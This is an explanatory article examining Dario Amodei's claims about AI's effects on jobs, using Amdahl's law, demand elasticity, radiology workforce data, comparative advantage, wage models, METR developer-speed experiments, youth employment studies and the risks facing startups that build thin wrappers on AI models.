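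S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, s is how many times faster AI does that share, and S is the speedup of the whole job. If a report used to take 100 hours and AI does 95 hours of that work instantly, 5 hours are left, and the worker can produce 20 reports in the time one used to take. If AI is only 10 times faster, its share takes 9.5 hours and the whole report takes 14.5, a speedup of about 6.9.

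A worker can avoid this second limit by starting another report while the AI is busy. Checking the AI's work is harder to avoid. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, the worker spends 9.5 hours checking, and the gain is again 6.9 times, however fast the AI is. Epoch AI's tests of office work suggest that checking was still a large part of the job in 2026.

If AI does 99% of the work instantly, a worker can produce 100 times as much. Amodei said that "it becomes harder" then, but Amdahl's law doesn't explain why, since by its measure the worker is more productive than ever. One difficulty is that an employer who keeps the same staff has to sell 100 times as much. Another is that the last 1% is now the only thing slowing the process down, so developers have a strong reason to automate it next.

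### Whether customers want twenty times as much

In May 2026, Amodei made a similar argument onstage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Fortune (2026) reported that he talked about automating 90% of a job and invoked the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found many new uses for them. The economist Torsten Slok had already claimed that the same was happening with cheaper legal, consulting and financial services. In its report on Slok, Fortune (2026) objected that the paradox applies only when a lower price creates new demand.

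Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If AI makes workers 20 times as productive and the price therefore falls to a twentieth of its old level, sales are multiplied by 20^e, assuming e stays constant. Each sale needs a twentieth of the labour, so the number of jobs is multiplied by 20^e ÷ 20, or 20^(e−1).

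| Elasticity | Sales | Jobs, if there were 1,000 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 times as many | 224 |
| 1 | 20 times as many | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 89 times as many | 4,472 |

The same gain in productivity can therefore destroy most of the jobs in an industry or more than quadruple them. Few people would file more tax returns because an accountant charged less, but many small businesses might commission their own software if it cost a twentieth as much. Still, the result in the last row requires customers to buy 89 times as much as before, which is hard to imagine for most services. Economists usually estimate elasticities from much smaller price changes, so they can't confidently predict what would happen after a twentyfold fall.

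Prices may also fall by less than the saving in labour, because AI costs money to run and companies may keep part of the gain as profit. If the price fell only tenfold, half the jobs would go at an elasticity of 1, instead of none. At 1.5, jobs would grow by 58% instead of more than quadrupling.

Workers who lose their jobs this way may find others, because customers who pay less for accounting have more to spend on other things. This has happened repeatedly since the Industrial Revolution, and it works as long as those other things also need people to produce them.

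### What happened to the radiologists

Amodei gave radiology as an example of a profession that survived automation. He recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had predicted that AI would replace radiologists. Amodei said that AI had become better than radiologists at reading scans, but that there weren't fewer of them. He said they now talked patients through their scans, so "the most highly technical part of the job has gone away" while demand for the human skill remained.

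In 2016, Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, and said people should stop training new ones, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In 2025, Hinton explained that he had been speaking only about analysing images.

Amodei was right about the numbers. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings for radiologists, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025.

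He was only partly right about how well AI reads scans. In 2017, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Smithsonian's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* reports that AI now interprets some images as well as or better than trained radiologists. But most models detect only one condition in one kind of image, and Mousa found that accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data the developers didn't use. One radiologist described a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

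Pairing a doctor with a computer doesn't automatically solve this. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Smithsonian the hypothetical example of an AI that finds 95% of the nodules in a lung scan while radiologists find 90%. If their misses were unrelated, together they would miss only 1 nodule in 200. In practice, the computer may influence the radiologist. In a 2004 trial described by Mousa, specialists who read mammograms with an early computer aid found barely half of the cancers, while a group that read the same films without it found 68%. Many seemed to take a lack of warnings as a sign that the film was clean. That software was far more primitive than today's, but doctors can still trust a program too much.

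### Whether radiologists mostly talk to patients

Amodei's account of what radiologists do all day is the weakest part of the example. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) combined two studies in which observers timed radiologists at work. Performing and interpreting scans took 66.7% of their time, while communicating with patients took 0.2%, or about one minute of an eight-hour day.

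*Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013) gives a much lower figure for reading scans. It describes one of the same two studies, in which an observer followed 14 radiologists at three hospitals around Vancouver for about 154 hours and found that they spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images. Langlotz's figure is higher partly because he counts performing procedures together with interpretation, and partly because his other study followed a trainee specialist in brain imaging. Patients took up only part of the Vancouver radiologists' remaining time. The radiologists also supervised scans, taught, attended meetings and advised other doctors, and people interrupted them six times an hour on average.

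Patients usually hear their results from the doctor who ordered the scan. *Communicating with patients in the age of online portals* calls this the traditional model and says most patients still prefer it. *I was seen by a radiologist* cites a study in which 80–90% of radiologists did not talk with patients before or after imaging, because they lacked time or weren't sure it was worthwhile.

*The identity and role of the radiologist in 2020*, a survey of 1,262 European radiologists, found more patient contact, with 76% regularly meeting patients face to face. Most of those meetings were during an ultrasound or a procedure, when the radiologist has to be in the room. Even radiologists who see patients every day can spend most of the day looking at images.

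Radiologic technologists, who position patients and operate the machines, walk patients through scans more often than radiologists do. Technologists are also in short supply. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of them, roughly 600 fewer than expected for a labour market of its size. Their median pay there is about $142,000, a quarter of what the average American radiologist earns. If AI ever reduces radiology to its human side, that work may continue at a much lower salary than radiologists earn now.

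### Why radiologists still have jobs

AI hasn't taken over the technical part of radiologists' work, so we can't yet learn from radiology what happens to a profession when it does. About half of American radiologists use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, but Langlotz concludes that the tools approved so far for detecting and prioritising abnormalities have a minimal effect on their workload.

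Rules and insurance are part of the reason. The American public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Mousa reports that many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, because one fault could harm thousands of patients. A commenter on her article argued that these barriers explain more than demand for scans does, and that professions without them, such as software development, should expect a different outcome. If that is right, most office workers have less protection than radiologists.

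The barriers have begun to weaken in Europe. Hall (2026), in *The Reading Room Podcast*, reports that the company Vara has won European certification for software that can declare a screening mammogram normal without a radiologist looking at it. Lunit, another company, announced that its software would be the second reader of mammograms in Stockholm. In the United States, the head of New York City's public hospitals has said that AI could already replace a great many radiologists, a claim that AuntMinnie disputes. Wendie Berg, a breast imaging specialist in Pittsburgh, told Hall that she worried about pay. Many breast radiologists are paid per scan, and screening mammograms bring in much of that income.

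Demand for scans has also grown. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans within a year. Mousa found that no radiologists lost their jobs, and that the use of imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. She attributes this to elastic demand. Patients rarely pay the full price of a scan themselves, but the wait for results had halved, so doctors ordered more. Better scanners also arrived in those years, so the switch to digital images doesn't explain all of the increase.

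AI may reduce radiologists' work faster than demand for scans increases it. Langlotz estimates that within five years AI could cut the hours needed for a given amount of work by 33%, with a range of 14% to 49%. He expects growth in scans to more than make up for this, noting that the number of CT and other cross-sectional scans has nearly doubled in a decade. But even doubling in ten years means growing by only about 41% in five, and scans would have to grow by 49% to keep total hours level. On his central estimate, hours would fall by about 5%, which the present shortage of radiologists could absorb. At the top of his range, they would fall by 28%. Langlotz considers his estimates the upper end of what is likely, since not every hospital will adopt every tool. Even so, radiologists' jobs look secure for five years mainly because AI is expected to do only about a third of the work.

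### What comparative advantage means

Amodei told Kamath that "comparative advantage is surprisingly powerful", and illustrated this with a worker who does the last 5% of the work. That worker is valuable mainly because AI can't do the 5%, or can't do it well, so the work stops without a person. This is the bottleneck in Amdahl's law. Comparative advantage, which David Ricardo described in 1817, applies even when one side is better at everything.

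Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 60 pages of analysis or handle 12 client calls, while a person can write 2 pages or handle 1 call. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 5 pages for every call it takes, while the person gives up only 2. If the person takes one call from the AI, the AI writes 5 more pages and the person writes 2 fewer, so together they produce 3 more pages. The person should therefore handle calls, and can charge between 2 and 5 pages' worth for each.

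So there is work for the person as long as the AI is more valuable doing something else, but that work may pay very little. If a page sells for $10, an hour of calls earns between $20 and $50. If AI becomes so plentiful that a page sells for 10 cents, the same hour earns between 20 and 50 cents, even though the person's comparative advantage hasn't changed.

The economist Noah Smith is a well-known defender of the optimistic side of this argument. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he complains that readers thought he was promising good jobs for everyone however capable AI becomes, when he had claimed only that they were possible. Writing for Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) makes the opposing case in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, arguing that comparative advantage can hold even when wages are too low to buy enough food. The two claims don't contradict each other,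 because comparative advantage guarantees only that people can gain something from trading with AI. How much they gain depends on how scarce AI is.

AI is quickly becoming less scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, work that costs $100 to do with AI today would cost $7.69 in a year and 59 cents in two, and a person competing for exactly that work could charge no more. The most capable models will remain limited for longer. Epoch AI also estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, far fewer than today's workforce of more than three billion people.

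### If AI could do every job

Once AI can do the last 5% too, Amodei's bottleneck argument no longer applies. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who has served on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, worked out what might follow. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

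He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality, crafts and live performance, can stay the same size without limiting the rest of the economy. It is more efficient to put some compute into all the bottleneck work than to leave some of it entirely to people, which Ricardo's principle seems at first to suggest. The part left to people would stay fixed while the AI's part kept expanding, and this would limit the whole economy. People can still do bottleneck work alongside the machines.

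In this economy, a person's work is worth the compute it saves. If AI needs a certain amount of compute to do what a nurse does in an hour, no employer will pay a nurse more than that compute costs. Supplementary work pays less than it would cost to automate, since otherwise someone would automate it. Wages stay above zero but stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. If all human work were worth 1 unit of compute and machines supplied another 99, workers would receive at most 1% of income.

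A small share of a huge economy can still be a lot of money. Restrepo proves that in his model, total wages never fall below their level before AI. If they did, a group of workers could leave, set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, which would be worth more than what they were earning. In a competitive economy, people would take any such opportunity. The proof covers workers as a whole, however, and some could still lose badly. If algorithms improve suddenly while compute is plentiful, wages in an occupation drop when AI learns the occupation's last remaining task. In his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek similarly argues that automation will probably raise wages in general up to some threshold and then make them collapse.

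Restrepo's zone without AI needs land and energy, and it would have to compete for them with an economy full of machines. He concedes that his proof fails if such resources are scarce, though he thinks AI would also help to expand their supply. Barnett's pessimism starts from the same point. He uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology (A), labour (L), capital (K) and land (W):

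Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

The wage is the extra output from one more worker. If a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, and AI increases the effective number of workers a hundredfold while capital and land stay the same, the wage falls by 84%. If capital such as factories and roads also grows a hundredfold, the wage falls by only 37%, entirely because land hasn't grown. Technology would have to become 1.6 times as productive to make up for that.

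Barnett accepts that innovation might well do this for many years, but he doesn't think it can do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100. His argument about physical limits supports dates that early only if AI speeds up innovation enough to reach those limits within decades. The 20-year figure depends more on whether AI workers multiply faster than the factories and roads they need.

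Cheap labour would also make many goods cheap, so a person earning very little might still afford taxi rides and legal advice. Food and housing are the exceptions, because they need land, which machines would also use. Barnett stresses that he is predicting wages rather than living standards, since people could live on dividends, charity or government payments. Restrepo suggests sharing the income from compute, either through a universal income or by treating compute as a public resource like land.

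The cost of robots could delay all of this. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption in Restrepo's model, making physical work more expensive to automate than thinking. Labour can then keep a positive share of income even if compute grows without limit, because the economy still needs people for some physical tasks. This result depends on robots remaining costly, and Amodei thought AI might change that.

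The last candidate is work that people want other people to do. This "relational sector" was one of the first suggestions when the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discussed what would stay valuable in *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026). Amodei thought AI might surpass most people even at the human touch, and Restrepo asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI did the job better. Many people probably wouldn't. But people still watch humans play chess, decades after programs began beating the best players, because they care who is playing as well as how good the moves are. A grieving family may also care who conducts a funeral. Nobody knows how many jobs are like this, or how much customers would pay for a person once AI costs almost nothing.

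## Coding before software engineering, and the advice to young people

Kamath also asked which industries AI would disrupt and what a 20- or 25-year-old in India should study. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei suggested work that involves relating to people. He said coding, software engineering, mathematics and science were becoming "more and more AI-focused".

Kamath asked whether Amodei meant coding or engineering, which Kamath considered completely different. Amodei answered that AI models were taking over coding first and that "the broader task of software engineering will take longer", though he expected AI to do that end to end as well. He said that design, making something useful, knowing what customers want and managing teams of AI models "may still be present" as work for people. He gave no dates, but a month earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he had predicted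 that AI might be only six to twelve months from handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish (Fortune, 2026).

### One feature, from request to upkeep

Coding is writing the program text. Software engineering also includes deciding what to build, designing it, testing it and keeping it working for years. Suppose a clinic's receptionist asks for a program that texts reminders to patients, because many of them miss appointments.

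| Step | What happens at the clinic | Who mostly does it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | An engineer asks why patients don't come, and learns that many tried to cancel but couldn't get through by phone | A person |
| Deciding what to build | The reminder will let patients cancel by replying | A person |
| Design | The text must not reveal a patient's condition, and staff need a list of messages that failed | A person, with suggestions from AI |
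| Coding | Writing the program that finds the next day's appointments and sends the texts | AI |
| Testing | Checking that a patient who has cancelled gets no reminder | AI, with a person reviewing the results |
| Release | Connecting the program to the real patient records and switching it on | AI does many of the steps, and a person approves them |
| Upkeep | The clocks change and reminders go out an hour late | A person reports the problem, and AI finds and fixes it |

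Only the fourth row is coding. If the engineer had skipped the work in the first row, even a perfect program would have sent reminders to patients who already knew they weren't coming and still had no way to tell anyone.

The last column is approximate, but it fits the best data on how people and an AI agent divide this work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

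Knowing how to code made little difference to the results. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a success Anthropic could verify, such as a program passing its tests, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Understanding the problem mattered more. Novices at the task succeeded in 15% of all their sessions, compared with 28–33% for people at intermediate level or above. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert by this measure.

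These results support Kamath's distinction, with some reservations. An AI model judged both the user's expertise and whether the session succeeded, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. The analysis also leaves out sessions that run without a person, in which AI presumably makes more of the decisions.

People may not keep doing the planning for long, either. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, when someone had to choose the next step. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This fits Amodei's prediction, though choosing the next research step is still easier than discovering that a clinic is trying to solve the wrong problem.

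### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

Amodei had held the view he gave Kamath for nearly a year, and had made a more precise forecast in March 2025. In the official transcript, Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. Programmers would still have to specify what an app was for, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. He expected AI eventually to take over these tasks too, which he called "all those little islands".

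He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all software, he was far too early. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code had authored about 4% of the changes saved on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. That figure covers only one tool and leaves out AI-written code that developers submit under their own names, but it is far below 90%.

The forecast was more accurate at Anthropic itself, though it was late there too. In October 2025, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said "on many teams" but not uniformly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had talked to Anthropic employees, estimates in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the true figure was nearer 50% of *merged* code, meaning code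 added to the company's shared programs. Counting single-use scripts would bring the figure closer to 90%.

By January 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. He had submitted 27 changes in one day without typing any of them. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports a lower figure from Anthropic's filing to sell shares: Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. On this stricter count, the forecast came true up to a year late. Redwood Research objected less to the delay than to Amodei's claim that he had already been right. It also pointed out that critics often misquote Amodei, who said only that AI *might* be writing essentially all code within a year.

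His Davos prediction is also behind schedule, although its latest date is January 2027. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, which *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* rounds to a quarter. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Even so, the figure was up from under 1% in February, when Amodei spoke to Kamath. If it keeps rising at close to that rate, he will have missed the date by much less than the sceptics.

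### Share of code, productivity and jobs

Google DeepMind's figures look very different from Anthropic's because the two companies counted different things. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. If an engineer tells an agent which fault to fix and the agent writes every line, the code counts as AI-written under Anthropic's method, and the change counts as needing a human under Google's. The same company could therefore truthfully report that AI wrote 90% of its code and that 88% of its code changes needed a human.

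A high share of AI-written code also doesn't mean much higher productivity. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 useful lines a day, but an agent now adds 900 lines of charts and tools that nobody needed. AI has written 90% of the code, and the engineer's work is worth about the same as before. Or suppose coding took up 40% of the engineer's week and AI now does all of it instantly. AI writes 100% of the code, but the other 60% of the work takes as long as before, so the engineer gets only about 1.7 times as much done.

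The amount of code is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic also says in its filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If the engineers were typing no more than they did in 2024, Claude must have written about 98% of the lines. The engineers' output probably grew much less than the amount of code. The Next Web notes an earlier report in which Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code but estimated that their output had grown about fourfold. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that an engineer's productivity would less than double if AI wrote 90% of the code.

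More code can also cause problems later in development. A build is the automatic process that assembles changed code into a working program. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that the success rate of builds has fallen to 70.8%, its lowest in five years. So testing and release are holding up the work, as Amdahl's law would predict.

### Timing developers with and without AI

METR has run the most careful experiments on developers' speed. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of the first, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task, so the two groups of tasks should have been about equally hard. With the tools of early 2025, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a likely range of 2% to 39%. On average,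 they thought AI had saved them about a fifth of their time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first now needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers needed 4% less. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes no effect. METR warns that these results are unreliable and that the true benefit is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers had less reason to accept working without AI.

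An experiment can miss a large gain from AI if developers hold back tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for three of them but does nothing for the rest. AI saves 15 of the 100 hours, but if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger gains in the same data. The speedup was 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. These gains are modest, but the reanalysis could not include tasks that developers never submitted.

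METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much difference AI made to their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. For example, a researcher might build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on it before.

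Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down developers in the first experiment. The two results don't contradict each other, since they come from different people answering different questions, but they are a reason to trust the direction of the survey's results more than their size.

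Engineers' jobs, like those of accountants and lawyers, depend on demand for their work as well as on productivity. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, Amodei has argued that when Claude writes 90% of the code, a company usually needs "just as many software engineers", because they spend their time on review, supervision and harder problems. He also claimed that Anthropic's teams were roughly ten times as productive, a far larger gain than any METR found. A fast-growing AI company may well have ten times as much software worth building, but a bank that needs one payroll system probably doesn't.

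### What Amodei advised

Amodei had already told Kamath's audience to look for work that involves other people. He added work in the physical world, and jobs that combine both with analytical skill, which he thought radiology did. Kamath then asked what a 25-year-old wanting to make money over the next decade should choose "outside of something which has a physical interface". Amodei suggested building products on AI or joining another part of its supply chain, such as semiconductors, which involve traditional engineering and the physical world.

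He also recommended critical thinking, which he said "may be the most important thing to success" when AI can generate anything. He said people need "street smarts" to avoid falling for fake images and videos, holding false beliefs or getting scammed. He gave this concern as one of many reasons Anthropic doesn't make models that generate images or video.

The advice is sensible for the next few years but harder to rely on for the decade Kamath asked about, because Amodei thinks AI may eventually outdo most people at these kinds of work too. A 25-year-old who retrains as an electrician is betting that robots will improve much more slowly than programs have. That is reasonable given how far behind robots are, but Amodei didn't mention the bet when he gave the advice.

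His advice about fakes also needs refining. Looking for mistakes, such as a hand with six fingers, works less well with each new generation of image models. Checking who published a video and whether anyone else recorded the same event will keep working for longer. The developers in METR's study also show that people can hold false beliefs about AI without anyone faking anything.

### What has happened to young workers so far

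The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by 11% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, while it grew by 10% in the other three. Relative to November 2022 levels, young workers' employment was then 19% lower in the exposed groups than in the others, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and in the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%.

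Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where they use it mainly for help with tasks.

It is much less certain that AI caused this. Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference between the most and least exposed groups halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. The pandemic's disruption of education could explain some of that. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect.

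Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed high interest rates instead. But adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the result, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. A bigger problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP sample but by only 2 in a large government survey, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a shorter summary by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), reports that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. The ADP sample also has few small firms, so it could miss young people who join start-ups.

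Research from other countries is mixed. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number of employees. This matches the American pattern of reduced hiring rather than dismissals. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the job market was weak for young people generally, though AI could still have made it worse in some occupations.

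AI has probably made it somewhat harder for young people to get a first job in some occupations. The American gap has widened for more than three years and is largest where AI replaces tasks, and the French data support the same conclusion. But 19% is closer to the top of the plausible range than to the middle.

### Whether the advice fits the evidence

Some of the evidence supports Amodei's advice to work with people. Thompson, writing about the 2025 version of the Stanford study in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, notes that employment held steady or grew in less exposed jobs such as home health aide. But working with people isn't enough to make a job safe. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list receptionists and bank tellers among jobs with relatively high exposure, and therapists and social workers among those with relatively low exposure. Customers go to a teller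 for the transaction, which an app can handle. Jobs are safer when the relationship is a large part of what people need. Home health aides are also poorly paid in the United States, so the job may not suit someone who wants what Kamath called "a capitalistic win".

Amodei said little about experience, which seems to matter as much as the choice of industry. A 40-year-old programmer has so far been much safer than a 23-year-old one. The young programmer's problem is getting a first job, which they need in order to gain experience. Employers may regret hiring fewer junior programmers, because these are the people they would otherwise promote in ten years.

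In the Claude Code sessions, most of the benefit of expertise came from moving beyond novice level, and deep mastery added only a little more. This suggests that someone who learns accounting or plant biology reasonably well, then uses AI to build tools for it, may do better than someone who avoids software. That approach is close to Amodei's suggestion of building on AI, but it requires learning another field first. A beginner who relies on AI for everything may never get beyond novice level.

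### If everyone took the same advice

Career advice that works for one person can fail when millions follow it. Someone who leaves programming for nursing hardly changes the market for nurses. If a large share of a generation does the same, they compete with one another, and wages fall or some of them can't find jobs.

For every 1,000 American workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 570 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations and 430 were in the rest. By June 2026, the exposed groups had lost about 63 jobs and the others had gained about 43, offsetting roughly two-thirds of the loss. If one in five of the original 570 had tried to move, another 114 people would have been looking for work in the less exposed occupations, equal to 27% of the 430 already employed there.

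Semiconductors could absorb even fewer of the millions of young Indians who start looking for work every year, because chip factories are extremely expensive but employ relatively few people. Training also takes time. When a shortage pushes up engineers' pay, many students enrol at once and graduate together four years later, when the shortage may have gone. There is more room for people to build on AI because a new product can create new demand, though not if thousands of founders build the same one.

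Critical thinking is the exception because it stays valuable as more people learn it. It gives no applicant an advantage if they all have it, but scams are less profitable when more people are hard to fool, and that protects even those who never learned to spot a fake.

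## Thin wrappers and businesses that can survive better models

Amodei's advice to build on AI carries an obvious risk, which Kamath had already raised on behalf of Indian founders. In The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei said there were many opportunities at the "application layer", the products that other companies build on a model. Anthropic released a new model every two or three months, and each one made something possible that would not have worked before. He therefore didn't expect models sold through an API to become a commodity that buyers choose on price alone.

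Kamath imagined building an application on Claude in JP Nagar, a Bangalore neighbourhood, and finding customers for it. He said it was "but a matter of time" before Anthropic would want the revenue, and that Anthropic would probably make a better version. His friends at Harvey had the same worry about OpenAI.

Amodei replied that any business needs a moat, an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. He warned against building a wrapper, a product that adds little more than a prompt or an interface to someone else's model. Anthropic isn't the only threat to such a product, he said, because "anyone can eat that revenue". In many fields, he said, it would be inefficient for Anthropic to compete. But he would not promise that Anthropic would stay out of products, and said "we should be honest about that".

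### Why wrappers are easy to copy

Suppose a start-up charges each lawyer $50 a month to check leases. Its program adds a page of instructions to each lease and sends both to Claude, which costs the start-up $5 a month per lawyer. A competitor can write a similar page in an afternoon and charge $40. Another can charge $30, and the price keeps falling until it is close to $5. The start-up loses its profit even if Anthropic never offers its own product for checking leases.

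Better models can also make a product unnecessary. Early language models could read only a few pages at a time, so some companies built software that split long documents into pieces. Later models could read a whole contract at once, and much of that software lost its purpose. Amodei described frequent model releases as opportunities, but they also close off older opportunities. A founder who needs six months to build a product will see two or three new models released before launch.

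### A test for founders

Amodei told Kamath that start-ups use Claude for biological discovery, which would be inefficient for Anthropic to do itself because most of its staff aren't biologists. He said a company in financial services has to understand a huge amount of regulation to comply with it. Code is different, he said, because Anthropic's staff write it themselves. They made Claude Code as an internal tool, learned from using it, and became what he called "very strong competitors".

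A founder could turn his answer into four questions:

1. What would customers lose if they used Claude or ChatGPT directly?
2. Will they still need the product when the models improve?
3. Do the model company's own employees do this kind of work every day?
4. If the model company lacks something it would need, such as expertise, could it hire or buy it?

Amodei didn't think Anthropic's advantage in code would extend to every industry. But it could extend to most office work, because large companies also employ lawyers, accountants, salespeople and marketers. On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins for Cowork, its tool for people who don't code, that each prepare Claude for a particular kind of work. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* lists 11, including ones for sales, marketing, customer support, legal work, finance and biology research.

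So Anthropic already had tools in both fields that Amodei told Kamath it made little sense for Anthropic to enter. He also didn't mention the legal plug-in, released less than three weeks earlier, when Kamath brought up Harvey.

### Biology and finance after the interview

Anthropic soon bought some of the biology expertise that Amodei had said it lacked. In April 2026 it acquired Coefficient Bio for roughly $400 million, as Muppidi and Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*. The start-up was eight months old and had fewer than ten employees, nearly all of them former researchers at the drug company Genentech, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*. The price came to more than $40 million per employee, but Anthropic paid in shares, and the total was only about 0.1% of its February valuation.

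This move was less sudden than it looks, because Anthropic had launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, four months before the interview, according to mHealthSpot's *Anthropic buys AI biotech startup Coefficient Bio for $400 million*. Anthropic was selling research tools, so Amodei's point still holds for a company that owns a promising drug or runs a laboratory producing data nobody else has. A start-up selling similar tools has much less protection, though its founders may be happy if Anthropic buys it.

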